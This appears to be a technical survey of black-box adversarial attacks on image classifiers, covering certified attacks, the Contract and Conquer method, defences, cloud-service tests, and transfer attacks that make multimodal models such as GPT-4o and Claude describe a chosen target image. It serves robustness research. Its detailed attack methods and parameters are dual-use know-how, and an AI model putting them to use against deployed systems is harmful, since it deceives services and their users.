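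The certificate also covers only the label, whereas reliability as defined here requires the change to stay within ε as well. Even with σ = 0.025, the noise on a 224 by 224 picture typically changes at least one colour value by about 0.11 (29/255). An attacker with a fixed ε could handle this by counting a sample as a success only if it also stays within ε. The sampling bound and the rule for moving the centre would still hold.

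### Certifying a chosen label

To certify the label "bus", the attacker counts only the noisy copies that the victim labels "bus". The same bounds apply, because neither depends on which labels count as a success. If the victim labels all 200 copies "bus", the attacker can again be 99% confident that a new copy has at least a 97.7% chance of getting that label.

Hong and colleagues mention this extension but don't test it, and they expect a suitable cloud to be harder to find. Their two search methods would probably fail, because random images rarely get one particular label out of 1,000, and changing a network's features doesn't move the image towards "bus". Hong and colleagues suggest their near-perfect results on ImageNet may be due to ImageNet having 999 wrong labels for each image, an advantage that disappears when only one label counts.

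A reference image of a bus would be a more natural starting point if the victim still classifies it as a bus under the noise. But moving the centre an L2 distance of 60 in steps of 0.18 would take more than 300 checks, so the attacker would need binary search for most of the distance. No published result here shows how close to the cat photograph a certified "bus" cloud could get.

### Why a guarantee needs assumptions

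With a sampled certificate, a few images in the cloud may still fail to fool the classifier. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a stronger guarantee by producing regions of more than 10¹⁰⁰ images that are all adversarial. An attacker who sees only labels can't prove this for an arbitrary classifier, because they can't try every image in the region.

It is difficult to guarantee that an attack will find an adversarial example, because the victim might assign the label "cat" to every image within ε of the original except those in one tiny region, which any fixed number of queries could miss. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) prove in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that even for some simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is enough to certify how robust the victim is.

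In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to find adversarial examples "reliably". By this they mean that, with 99% probability over the victim classifier's random training data, the attacker causes at least half as many errors as one with full knowledge of the victim could. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the victim was trained, but not on which examples.

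Their lower bound comes from a counting argument. With two labels, q queries have at most 2^q possible sets of answers, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q plans for changing inputs. If each plan works on at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training might have produced, then 2^q · s must be at least 0.99. If s is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

On a simple artificial task, the number of queries needed to attack a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example provably grows in proportion to the size of the training set. This gives no figure for a ResNet, but it rules out a single query budget that works against every victim. A guarantee of success within a fixed number of rounds must therefore depend, directly or indirectly, on an assumption about the victim.

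### Contract and Conquer

An earlier attack has a guarantee, but not a numerical one. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) trains a surrogate on the victim's scores, attacks the surrogate, adds the resulting images to the training set and repeats. The paper proves that an example must transfer to the victim after some finite number of rounds, provided that the attacker can always fool the surrogate. The proof relies on the fact that an endless sequence of images in a limited region must contain images arbitrarily close together. Eventually a new image is so close to an earlier one, for which the surrogate has already learned the victim's scores, that the surrogate and the victim must agree on the new image too.

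A finite number of queries can still be too many. Using a small surrogate against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack needed an average of 32.8 queries to cause its first error when it started with 10 images and added 10 per round. When it started with 5 and added 5 per round, it caused no errors before reaching its iteration limit.

*Contract And Conquer* (March 2026), which shares an author with that paper, makes the images come together at a known rate by shrinking the search region. It also works with labels alone. For the cat photograph, it goes as follows:

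1. Choose 10,000 random images, keep the 299 closest to the cat photograph, and query the victim for their labels. Add the cat photograph to complete the training set.
2. Train a surrogate until it gives every image in the set the victim's label, with a clear lead over the runner-up.
3. Attack the surrogate within the current region, and call the result z_j.
4. Submit z_j to the victim. If the victim and the surrogate give it the same wrong label, the attack has succeeded.
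5. Otherwise, add z_j and the victim's label to the training set. Restrict the next search to images within c · ‖z_j − z_{j−1}‖_∞ of z_j, where c is slightly below 1, while staying within ε of the cat photograph. Then return to step 2.

### The lemma and its proof

The lemma makes three assumptions. The attack on the surrogate must succeed in every round. On every training image, the surrogate's top label must lead the runner-up by more than 2m in probability, where m is the margin. And when the image moves by an L-infinity distance r, no surrogate probability may change by more than G·r. Under these assumptions, the attack finds an adversarial example for the victim within n rounds, where n is the first whole number for which

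cⁿ · ε ≤ m/G.

The proof depends on the last two images, z_{j−1} and z_j. Each round shrinks the largest possible step between such images by a factor of c, so it eventually becomes shorter than m/G. A step that short cannot change any surrogate probability by m or more.

Suppose m = 0.1 and the surrogate gives z_{j−1} a probability of 0.65 for "lynx" and 0.35 for "cat". At z_j, "lynx" is still above 0.55 and "cat" is still below 0.45, so the surrogate labels both images "lynx". Because z_{j−1} is in the training set, the victim also labeled it "lynx". But the surrogate misclassifies z_j, so "lynx" is wrong and the victim must have mislabeled z_{j−1}.

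The proof shows that the previous image, z_{j−1}, was already adversarial, but the attack's stopping rule could have missed it. If the surrogate had labeled that image "lynx" and the victim had labeled it "bus", step 4 would have counted a failure because the labels differed. An attacker who wants any misclassification should stop as soon as the victim's label is wrong.

### Testing the guarantee

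With c = 0.99, ε = 0.125, m = 0.1 and G = 10, the lemma requires n ≥ ln(12.5)/ln(1/0.99) ≈ 251.3, so at least 252 rounds are needed. The table changes one of these values at a time.

| Change | Rounds the lemma allows |
|---|---|
| None | 252 |
| ε = 0.25 | 321 |
| G = 127.5 | 505 |
| c = 0.9 | 24 |

*Contract And Conquer* reports no values of m or G for its experiments, and G = 10 may be too low. If changing each colour value by 1/255 can shift one of the surrogate's probabilities by 0.5, G must be at least 127.5. Shrinking the region faster reduces the number of rounds but leaves less room for the next attack on the surrogate.

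The main problem comes from assuming that the attack on the surrogate always succeeds. Suppose the victim labels every image within ε "cat". Each round adds another image labeled "cat" to the surrogate's training set. By round 253, the search region is so small that the surrogate must label everything in it "cat", and the attack must fail, which contradicts the assumption.

The lemma shows that either the attacker finds an adversarial example within 252 rounds or the attack on the surrogate fails at some point. *Contract And Conquer* calls its assumptions "practically verifiable", and an attacker can see when the attack on the surrogate fails. But the attacker can't know this before starting, so the lemma doesn't guarantee success in advance. Such a failure also doesn't show that the victim is robust, since the region has shrunk around failed attempts and an adversarial example may lie elsewhere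 within ε.

In slides for a May 2026 talk on *Contract And Conquer*, co-author Mikhail Pautov presents a revised theorem that addresses part of this problem. It explicitly assumes that the shrinking regions contain adversarial examples for the victim as well as the surrogate. It also assumes a limit on how quickly the difference between the two models' outputs can change, which an attacker who sees only labels can't check. With the same four numbers, the revised theorem allows 780 rounds.

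### The ImageNet results

The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 500 queries per photograph. The first training set took about 300 queries, leaving about 200. Each round needs at least one query, so the attack couldn't run for 252 rounds. It made ten candidates per round, which allows about 20 rounds if it submits them all. The lemma, with the example values above, therefore doesn't explain the 100% success rate measured in these tests.

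The table gives the results on a ResNet-50 that returned only labels. GeoDA is a label-only attack that treats the classifier's decision boundary as nearly flat. All four attacks had a 100% success rate.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean L2 distance | Mean L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and Conquer | 488 | 35.1 | 0.153 |
| GeoDA | 525 | 49.7 | 0.180 |
| HopSkipJump, L-infinity version | 500 | 73.3 | 0.361 |
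| Sign-OPT | 548 | 48.0 | 0.551 |

The other attacks evidently had no strict distance limit, so their perfect scores mean little. The distances are more informative, and Contract and Conquer has the smallest ones here. On the transformer ViT-B, it again had the smallest mean L-infinity distance (0.165), but PAR, an attack designed for transformers, had a smaller mean L2 distance (38.8 against 49.3) and used only 322 queries.

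The 488 queries include those the attack makes after its first success. When it succeeds with queries left over, it reduces the radius and starts again, looking for a closer example, so it uses almost the whole budget on every image. An attacker who needs only one success might use far fewer queries, although building the training set still takes about 300.

When the victim models returned scores, Contract and Conquer again succeeded on every image, with mean L-infinity distances of 0.122 on ResNet-50 and 0.144 on ViT-B. The Square Attack succeeded on 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 26% on ViT-B, at a distance of 0.250. A 26% success rate is surprisingly low for such a large change, so the gap between the attacks may partly reflect the settings chosen for the Square Attack.

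### A mean distance above the limit

*Contract And Conquer* gives the search radius as 0.125, but the reported mean L-infinity distance of 0.153 is impossible if every example lies within 0.125 of its original. The experiments most likely used a radius of 0.25, which is the value given in Pautov's slides alongside the same results.

The Square Attack's results support the same conclusion. The paper lists the attack's limit as 32/255, or about 0.125, but the measured distance was 0.250 on every image. The experimenters say they gave all the methods the same initial search region, so the two attacks probably shared a limit of 0.25.

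A radius of 0.25 is about 64/255, four times the common budget of 16/255, and the mean distance of 0.153 is about 39/255. These results therefore don't show how often the attack would succeed within the common budget.

### No targeted test

*Contract And Conquer* defines targeted adversarial examples but reports no test that forces a chosen label. Its proof would also apply to targeted attacks. If the attack could make the surrogate output "bus" in every round, the proof would show that the victim had labeled one of the submitted images "bus".

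But that assumption is much harder to satisfy. The training set starts with the images closest to the cat photograph, which may include few buses or none, so the surrogate would have little information about what the victim labels "bus". After each failure, the search moves to a smaller region around an image that the victim has just labeled something other than "bus". A targeted version would probably need reference images of buses in the training set and a different rule for shrinking the region.

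## What defences and changing conditions do to success

A success rate measured on an undefended classifier may not hold if the system changes between the making of an adversarial image and its use. The owner may train the classifier to resist attacks, add noise to its answers, compress incoming images or replace the model. Most tests of how these changes reduce success use only attacks that accept any wrong label, so there is less evidence about attacks that force a chosen label.

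### Training on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within ε. In the min-max form that *Defense That Attacks* uses, the objective is

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where δ is the change to the image and y is the true label. In each round, a gradient attack on the current weights looks for a harmful δ (the inner maximum), and a training step then changes the weights so that x + δ gets the right label.

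Adversarial training usually reduces the success of targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, even though its inner attack accepts any wrong label. In the cat photograph, the raw score for "cat" is 0.46 higher than the score for "lynx" and 3.4 higher than the score for "bus". Suppose that a change within ε can shift the difference between two raw scores by 5 on an ordinary classifier but by only 1 on an adversarially trained one. An attacker can then get either wrong label from the ordinary classifier, but only "lynx" from the trained one.

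Measured success rates for targeted attacks are very low. GuidedRay's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.0% to 5.7%, and most strong attacks in the 2026 transfer benchmark reached 0.2% on ImageNet. The evidence on untargeted attacks is more detailed. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on ImageNet classifiers with ε = 4/255. LGV collects many variants of one surrogate by training it further. TREMBA and BASES combine surrogates with queries to the victim.

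| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The Square Attack uses no surrogate, which probably explains why its success rate fell least. The other three relied on ordinary surrogates, and the trained victims no longer share those models' weaknesses. But even the Square Attack missed most of the vulnerable images. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the model, succeeded 43.8% of the time on the trained ResNet-50 and 26.0% on Swin-L.

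More queries or iterations helped only a little. In a separate test, where higher success rates throughout suggest a larger ε, doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success on the trained ResNet-50 from 32.7% to 37.8%. Giving LGV five times as many iterations raised its success from 15.2% to 16.4%. A larger ε makes more difference. With ε = 16/255 and twice as many queries, the Square Attack reached 79% success, apparently on the trained classifier.

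Switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised BASES's success rate from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch cut it from 81.1% to 17.9%, so an attacker who guesses wrongly whether the target was adversarially trained can lose most of the attack's success.

*Defense That Attacks* found a larger benefit from adversarially trained surrogates at ε = 16/255. Its adversarially trained victims kept 48.1% accuracy against examples from ordinary surrogates but only 13.2% against examples from adversarially trained ones. Unlike Djilani and colleagues, it found that adversarially trained surrogates were also slightly better against ordinary victims, which kept 26.6% accuracy, compared with 32.9% when the surrogates were ordinary. The difference in ε may explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues transferred a basic gradient attack between adversarially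 trained classifiers, it succeeded 5.8% of the time at 4/255 and 37.2% at 16/255. All these results count any wrong label as a success, not just a chosen one.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

The ten-number linear classifier shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Its sum starts at −3, and an attacker who can change each number by more than 0.3 can make the sum positive. Suppose four of the numbers contribute −2.4 of the total. A classifier that used only those four would resist changes of up to 0.6 per number, but it would lose the other six, weak clues that might decide the label of another input.

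*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, using a fast form of adversarial training.

| ε | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 85.7% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |

At 12/255, accuracy without an attack fell to 71.1%. Newer methods reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss of accuracy without an attack and calls this common in adversarial training.

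Adversarial training also partly protects classifiers outside image classification. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, it cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. (The paper reports this as a 44.46% reduction, but that is roughly the share of successes that remained.) The retrained detectors had a third label, "adversarial", besides "normal" and "attack", so part of the gain may come from recognising the kinds of tampering seen in training.

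### Noisy answers

A defence that takes less computation is to add random noise to the input or the scores. The noise makes gradient estimates unreliable because attacks such as NES compare the scores at two nearby points, where the true difference is small.

In the toy classifier, the target score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant. Along the direction (1, 0.5, −1), the scores on the two sides were −0.4 and −0.6, a difference of 0.2. If the victim adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The true difference is only 0.14 times that, so the attacker gets the right sign 56% of the time. Averaging 100 answers at each point reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the difference to 0.14 and gives the right sign 92% of the time, but it takes 200 queries instead of two.

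For random directions, the typical signal is 2σ‖∇S‖, where σ is the size of the nudge and ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient. The ratio r of signal to noise is therefore

r = √2 · σ · ‖∇S‖ / τ for noise of size τ in the score, and

r = √2 · σ / ν for noise of size ν in every input number.

The gradient's length cancels in the second formula because a steep score amplifies the input noise as much as it amplifies the nudge. For a large image, matching the accuracy of a noiseless estimate takes about 1 + 1/r² times as many directions. With ν = 0.01, that is 51 times as many for σ = 0.001 but only 1.5 times as many for σ = 0.01, provided the score is still nearly linear over the longer distance. Noise should therefore hurt attacks that make tiny nudges more than attacks that try large changes.

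*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* mostly supports this. Its untargeted tests attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.01 for the input and 1 for the raw scores. Random logit scaling multiplies all raw scores by one random number.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Score noise | Random logit scaling |
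|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 25.1% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 21.1% |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 47.3% |

Adding noise to the classifier's scores lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 1% or less. The same noise was a weaker defence on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the Bandits attack still succeeded 76.0% of the time.

The paper's own defence, gradient confusion, makes non-random changes to the returned probabilities so that the slope they imply points away from the true one, while the top label stays the same. This cut the Square Attack's success rate to 30.7% on CIFAR-10. It also makes the probabilities less useful to honest customers. The changes added up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, compared with 0.11 for input noise.

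The experimenters then adapted the Square Attack to three of the defences on an ImageNet transformer. One version averaged ten model outputs per candidate, and the other, called Pendulum, was designed to exploit patterns in the defence.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| AAA, which distorts scores in a fixed pattern | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

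The paper takes the higher figure in each row as the worst case, which puts gradient confusion ahead. But the ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion on the same transformer. Averaging identical answers from a defence without randomness only wastes queries, so the drop in success to 24.0% isn't surprising. With 33.8% as the worst case, the lead over random logit scaling is too small to mean much on 1,000 images. The adapted tests also left out plain input and score noise, the defences that averaging is best suited to defeat.

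None of these tests forced a chosen label. Noise probably matters more for targeted attacks because their searches are longer. If noise made the Square Attack's searches on Inception-v3 ten times longer, the median would still be only 240 queries to cause any error but nearly 29,000 to force a randomly chosen label. Random logit scaling and gradient confusion leave the top label unchanged, so they don't protect against attacks that use only that label.

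Input noise also affects the final image the attacker submits. If the decision boundary is flat, the image must lie about two standard deviations of the noise past it to get the target label 98% of the time, as with a certified cloud of noisy images.

### Compressed, cleaned and photographed images

Many services process an image before classifying it, sometimes as a defence and sometimes only to save space. A 5 by 5 mean filter, for example, replaces each colour value with the average of 25 neighbouring values. If an attack has changed each value by +16/255 or −16/255 independently, the filter typically reduces the change to about 3.2/255. Shrinking a picture by averaging each 2 by 2 block halves such changes. Averaging barely reduces a change that has the same sign across a wide patch.

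Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of processing in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker had the classifier itself and lacked only the processing step, so these tests were not truly black-box. The plain attack ignored the processing. The adapted attack placed a small diffusion model, which cleans images by removing noise, in front of the classifier and averaged the loss over five random runs. DiffPure and ContrastDiff are larger diffusion-based cleaners. The untargeted tests used ε = 4/255 and the targeted tests used ε = 16/255.

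| Processing | Any error, plain | Any error, adapted | Chosen label, plain | Chosen label, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| JPEG, 20% quality | 19.4% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 5.8% | 62.0% |

JPEG compression almost always stopped the attack from forcing its chosen label when the attack ignored processing. It had little effect when the attack allowed for processing, even though the adapted attack had never used JPEG. The type of processing used to prepare the attack did matter against DiffPure, where untargeted success fell from 63.6% to 7.4% when a mean filter replaced the diffusion model. The defences also caused errors of their own. Among images that the classifier got right without processing, JPEG at this quality caused errors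 on 10.6% and DiffPure on 4.8%.

In the truly black-box tests of the 2026 benchmark, L2T got its chosen label through DiffPure 2.9% of the time at the same ε. The plain attack in the table scored zero even with access to the victim's classifier, so crafting the attack against a similar purifier seems essential. These results don't show how well that would work with a surrogate classifier. Query attacks can also adapt to defences. Djilani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which unanticipated preprocessing made black-box attacks seven times less effective, until the attackers changed their methods to account for it.

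A camera adds changes that the attacker controls even less. Kurakin and colleagues define a physical attack as one in which the classifier receives its input from a sensor, so angle, distance and lighting alter that input. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2017), which introduced expectation over transformation, describes the best-known demonstration of a chosen label, a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled "rifle" from most viewpoints. The attack used the classifier's gradients, so it shows that such objects exist but not that a black-box attacker can find one. Trying thousands of candidates is easy with image files, but each physical candidate has to be printed and photographed. A black-box attacker would probably have to develop the object mostly with surrogate models and simulated viewpoints.

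### When the owner replaces the model

Kuppa and colleagues wanted attacks that still work after the victim model changes. Transfer tests roughly show what happens to stored adversarial images when an owner switches models. The surrogate can stand for the old victim, against which the attacker had every advantage, and the other classifiers for possible replacements.

Examples made by basic attacks rarely still work when the classifier is replaced. With ε = 4/255, examples that Wang and colleagues built with PGD caused errors 100% of the time on the original ResNet-50, 2.8% of the time on three other ordinary classifiers, and 0.4% of the time on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With ε = 16/255, PGD examples forced the chosen label 99.4% of the time on the original but never on the three other ordinary classifiers. Examples built with OPS forced it on those three 11.7% of the time.

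A routine update usually changes a model less than a switch to a new architecture does, so more of the stored images should still work afterwards. *BlackboxBench* found noticeable untargeted transfer between different sizes of the same design, such as ResNet-34 and ResNet-152. Images that label-only attacks leave close to the decision boundary will probably fail most often.

Replacing an image cleaner with another would protect an owner less than replacing the classifier. In the processing tests, the adapted attack used only one diffusion cleaner to develop its examples, but they still caused errors 58% to 96% of the time after passing through eight other filters, compressors and cleaners. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching randomly between defences may also fail, because defences built for the same purpose tend to leave the same weaknesses.

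### Limits and monitoring

A query limit makes a search harder or stops it early. It should protect best against long targeted searches such as GSBA^K, which succeeded far less often with 5,000 queries than with 40,000. It does little against transfer attacks, and a strict limit also restricts customers who have many images to classify.

Monitoring looks for patterns across queries, such as long runs of nearly identical images. It can catch an attack that stays within the query limit, but the service has to store and compare past queries, which costs money and raises privacy questions. The service also has to handle false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, a service with a million honest accounts will have 1,000 false alarms, possibly far more than the number of attackers.

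### Defences that stop only weak attacks

A classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because a failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. Adding more attacks can lower this figure but not raise it. If one attack fools a classifier on 20% of images and a second fools it on a different 20%, its accuracy is 60% under both attacks, compared with 80% under either alone.

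Adversarial training can make a classifier look robust without being so, because the classifier may learn to defeat only the attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a classifier trained against a one-step gradient attack at ε = 8/255. It had the highest ordinary accuracy of the four methods compared, 84.9%, but got every image wrong under AutoAttack. The paper's own method did much better, but its accuracy at this ε was still only 51.3% under a 50-step gradient attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

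Gradient masking can also make a classifier look robust until a black-box attack fools it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted direct gradient attacks. But adversarial examples built on ordinary classifiers cut accuracy below 10% in most cases, while examples built on the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning left every victim above 40%. When a transfer attack does better than an attack with full access, the full-access attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

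Kurakin and colleagues ran a contest in 2017 in which attackers submitted programs without seeing the defences, which made it a black-box test. The contest shows that an average can conceal large differences in results.

| Defence | Average accuracy, all attacks | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, the HGD denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Second place, based on randomisation | 92.4% | 25.2% |
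| 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |

Stopping the many weak entries raises a defence's average, but a real attacker would choose the strongest entry. HGD did poorly against L2T in the 2026 benchmark, which supports the lower figure.

In the contest, the best untargeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time across all defences and the best targeted attack 40.2%, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. The team that won the targeted track had found in its own tests that targeted attacks did not transfer between models at all, so it aimed directly at several widely used public models. Its 40.2% may therefore partly reflect how many defenders had built on those models. If so, it overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar model.

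## Tests on deployed classifiers

Commercial classifiers are harder to study than the programs researchers wrote for the 2017 contest. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, point out that commercial services use different labels from public datasets and usually return several labels per picture. Both differences make it hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded.

### Early tests

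In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested their substitute-training method on classifiers hosted by three companies. They could see only the top label for each input. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of their adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. Any wrong label counted as a success. The companies' systems had trained these classifiers for the researchers' own accounts, so the tests covered commercial training tools but not a product that other people relied on.

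Three later teams attacked classifiers that companies had built themselves. Liu and colleagues, who had proposed attacking several surrogates at once, tried their images on Clarifai. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020) credits Liu and colleagues with the first targeted examples to transfer between models in large numbers. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two other Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities. Ilyas and colleagues' 2018 test on Google Cloud Vision is the most relevant here because it aimed for a chosen label. Mao and colleagues think the studies of cloud services before their own made too few observations for statistical tests. The Boundary Attack and Cloud Vision trials are best read as demonstrations rather than measurements of success rates.

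### Larger studies of cloud vision services

Two studies of transfer to cloud services reported very different success rates. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports that its attack, FFL-PGD, succeeded more than 90% of the time against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* tested the same attack with ε from 1 to 8 and reported "escape rates", which suggests that any wrong label counted as success.

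Mao and colleagues found much lower rates. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings. For object recognition, they applied each setting to the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and sent the resulting 36,000 adversarial images to four services.

To score the answers, they listed by hand which of a service's labels corresponded to each of the ten classes, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. An image was "misclassified" if no label for its true class remained, and "matched" if a label for the surrogate's wrong class appeared. The table gives averages over the settings with ResNet surrogates.

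| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These are the rates for an attacker who picks a setting at random, so one who chose well would succeed more often. That may explain part of the gap with the 90% in the earlier study, which was the rate for its best attack. However, the misclassification rate also includes photographs that the service would have failed to recognise without an attack.

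The matching rate is the closest measure here to a targeted success rate, but it overstates targeted success. Most of the algorithms were untargeted, so the "target" was often whatever wrong label the surrogate gave. A service can also return the matching label alongside the correct one. On Alibaba's service, 9.7% of images matched but only 6.4% lost their true label, so at least a third of the matching images still had the correct label too. Those images are failures for an attacker who needs "bus" instead of "cat".

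Mao and colleagues also tested gender classification on three of the services, since Google doesn't offer it. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted success are the same. The average success rate ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the direction of the change.

### Whether laboratory rankings held

Some earlier laboratory findings also held for the cloud services, including the ranking of three attacks by how often they cause errors. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, caused errors about 7 percentage points more often than PGD, which takes many steps, and 12 points more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack. FGSM and PGD did equally well at matching.

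Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted algorithms do worse than untargeted ones, even at producing a matching wrong label. But both of their targeted algorithms look for the smallest change that works, and such changes transfer poorly whatever the goal. DeepFool, an untargeted algorithm that also minimises the change, was just as bad at causing errors. The size of the change may also explain FGSM's lead. Its one full step moves nearly every colour value by ε, so the L2 distance is large, and they found that L2 distance predicts transfer far better than L-infinity distance.

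Other findings failed to carry over:

- Simpler surrogates were not consistently better, and no architecture was best. In particular, VGG lost the advantage that it had shown in the laboratory.
- A larger confidence margin κ often didn't help. The target's lead in probability predicted transfer better than its lead in raw score.
- Targeted examples did sometimes transfer, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that those built on a single model almost never did.

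The choice of algorithm mattered much more than the surrogate's depth. A statistical model based on the service and the surrogate's training explained 66% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the algorithm raised this to 90%, and then adding the surrogate's depth left it at 90%. The surrogates were all ResNets, in three depths, so this doesn't contradict the large differences between surrogates in later laboratory tests. The study predates most of the attacks in the 2026 transfer benchmark and used neither the logit loss nor feature mixing, so its results don't show whether that benchmark's ranking would hold on a cloud service.

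### When the answer is a description

The current evidence comes from multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. A user can classify a picture by asking the model what it shows. The model answers in free text, so there is no fixed list of labels and no score for each one.

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, uses a photograph as its target. Its surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. If the original photograph shows a cat and the target shows a bus, each of M-Attack's 300 steps changes a random crop of the cat photograph so that its embedding moves closer to that of a crop of the bus photograph. The limit on the total change is ε = 16/255,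 and the attack makes the image without querying the victim.

Li and colleagues scored the results in two ways. In the first, the victim model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a judge model, GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as a success. The judge's instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject, so an attack can count as a success even if the victim doesn't name the object in the target picture.

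The second way uses keywords, which people wrote for each target picture. GPT-4o checked which ones the victim's description matched, allowing for synonyms. Suppose the keywords for the bus photograph are "bus", "street" and "passengers". The description "people on a busy street" passes the loosest rule, which requires a quarter of the keywords. It also passes the middle rule, which requires half, if GPT-4o accepts "people" as a match for "passengers". Only the strictest rule, which requires every keyword, guarantees that the description mentions a bus.

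On 100 image pairs, the judge rated M-Attack successful against GPT-4o 95% of the time. At least one keyword matched 82% of the time, at least half 54% and all 13%. A test on 1,000 images shows that the threshold for the judge's score affects the success rate as much as the number of keywords required.

| Minimum similarity score | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
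| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

A threshold of 0.5 seems closest to "forced the chosen label", since the subject must be the same but details such as the colour of the bus can differ. The strictest rules probably require too much, because an attacker who wants "bus" doesn't care whether the description also mentions passengers.

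The loosest keyword rule also counts some chance matches. AttackVLM, an older attack, hardly transfers at all. In later tests on GPT-6 Astra, it matched at least one keyword 12% of the time with ε = 4/255 and 14% with ε = 16/255, while the judge counted 2% as successes in both cases. Quadrupling ε barely changed the match rate, so most of these matches are probably coincidences. A rate under this rule should appear next to the rate for unaltered pictures.

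### Newer models

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reran M-Attack on the successors to the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2025, again with 100 pairs, ε = 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3.

| Company | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | GPT-6 Astra: 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 88% |
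| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% |

The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol between the two tests, but a stricter or more lenient judge would have moved all three companies' results in the same direction. The jump for Anthropic's models also appears in keyword matching, where matches of every keyword rose from 3% to 30%. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to attack, possibly because a company's newer image encoder can be either more or less like CLIP than its old one, but nobody outside the company can check this.

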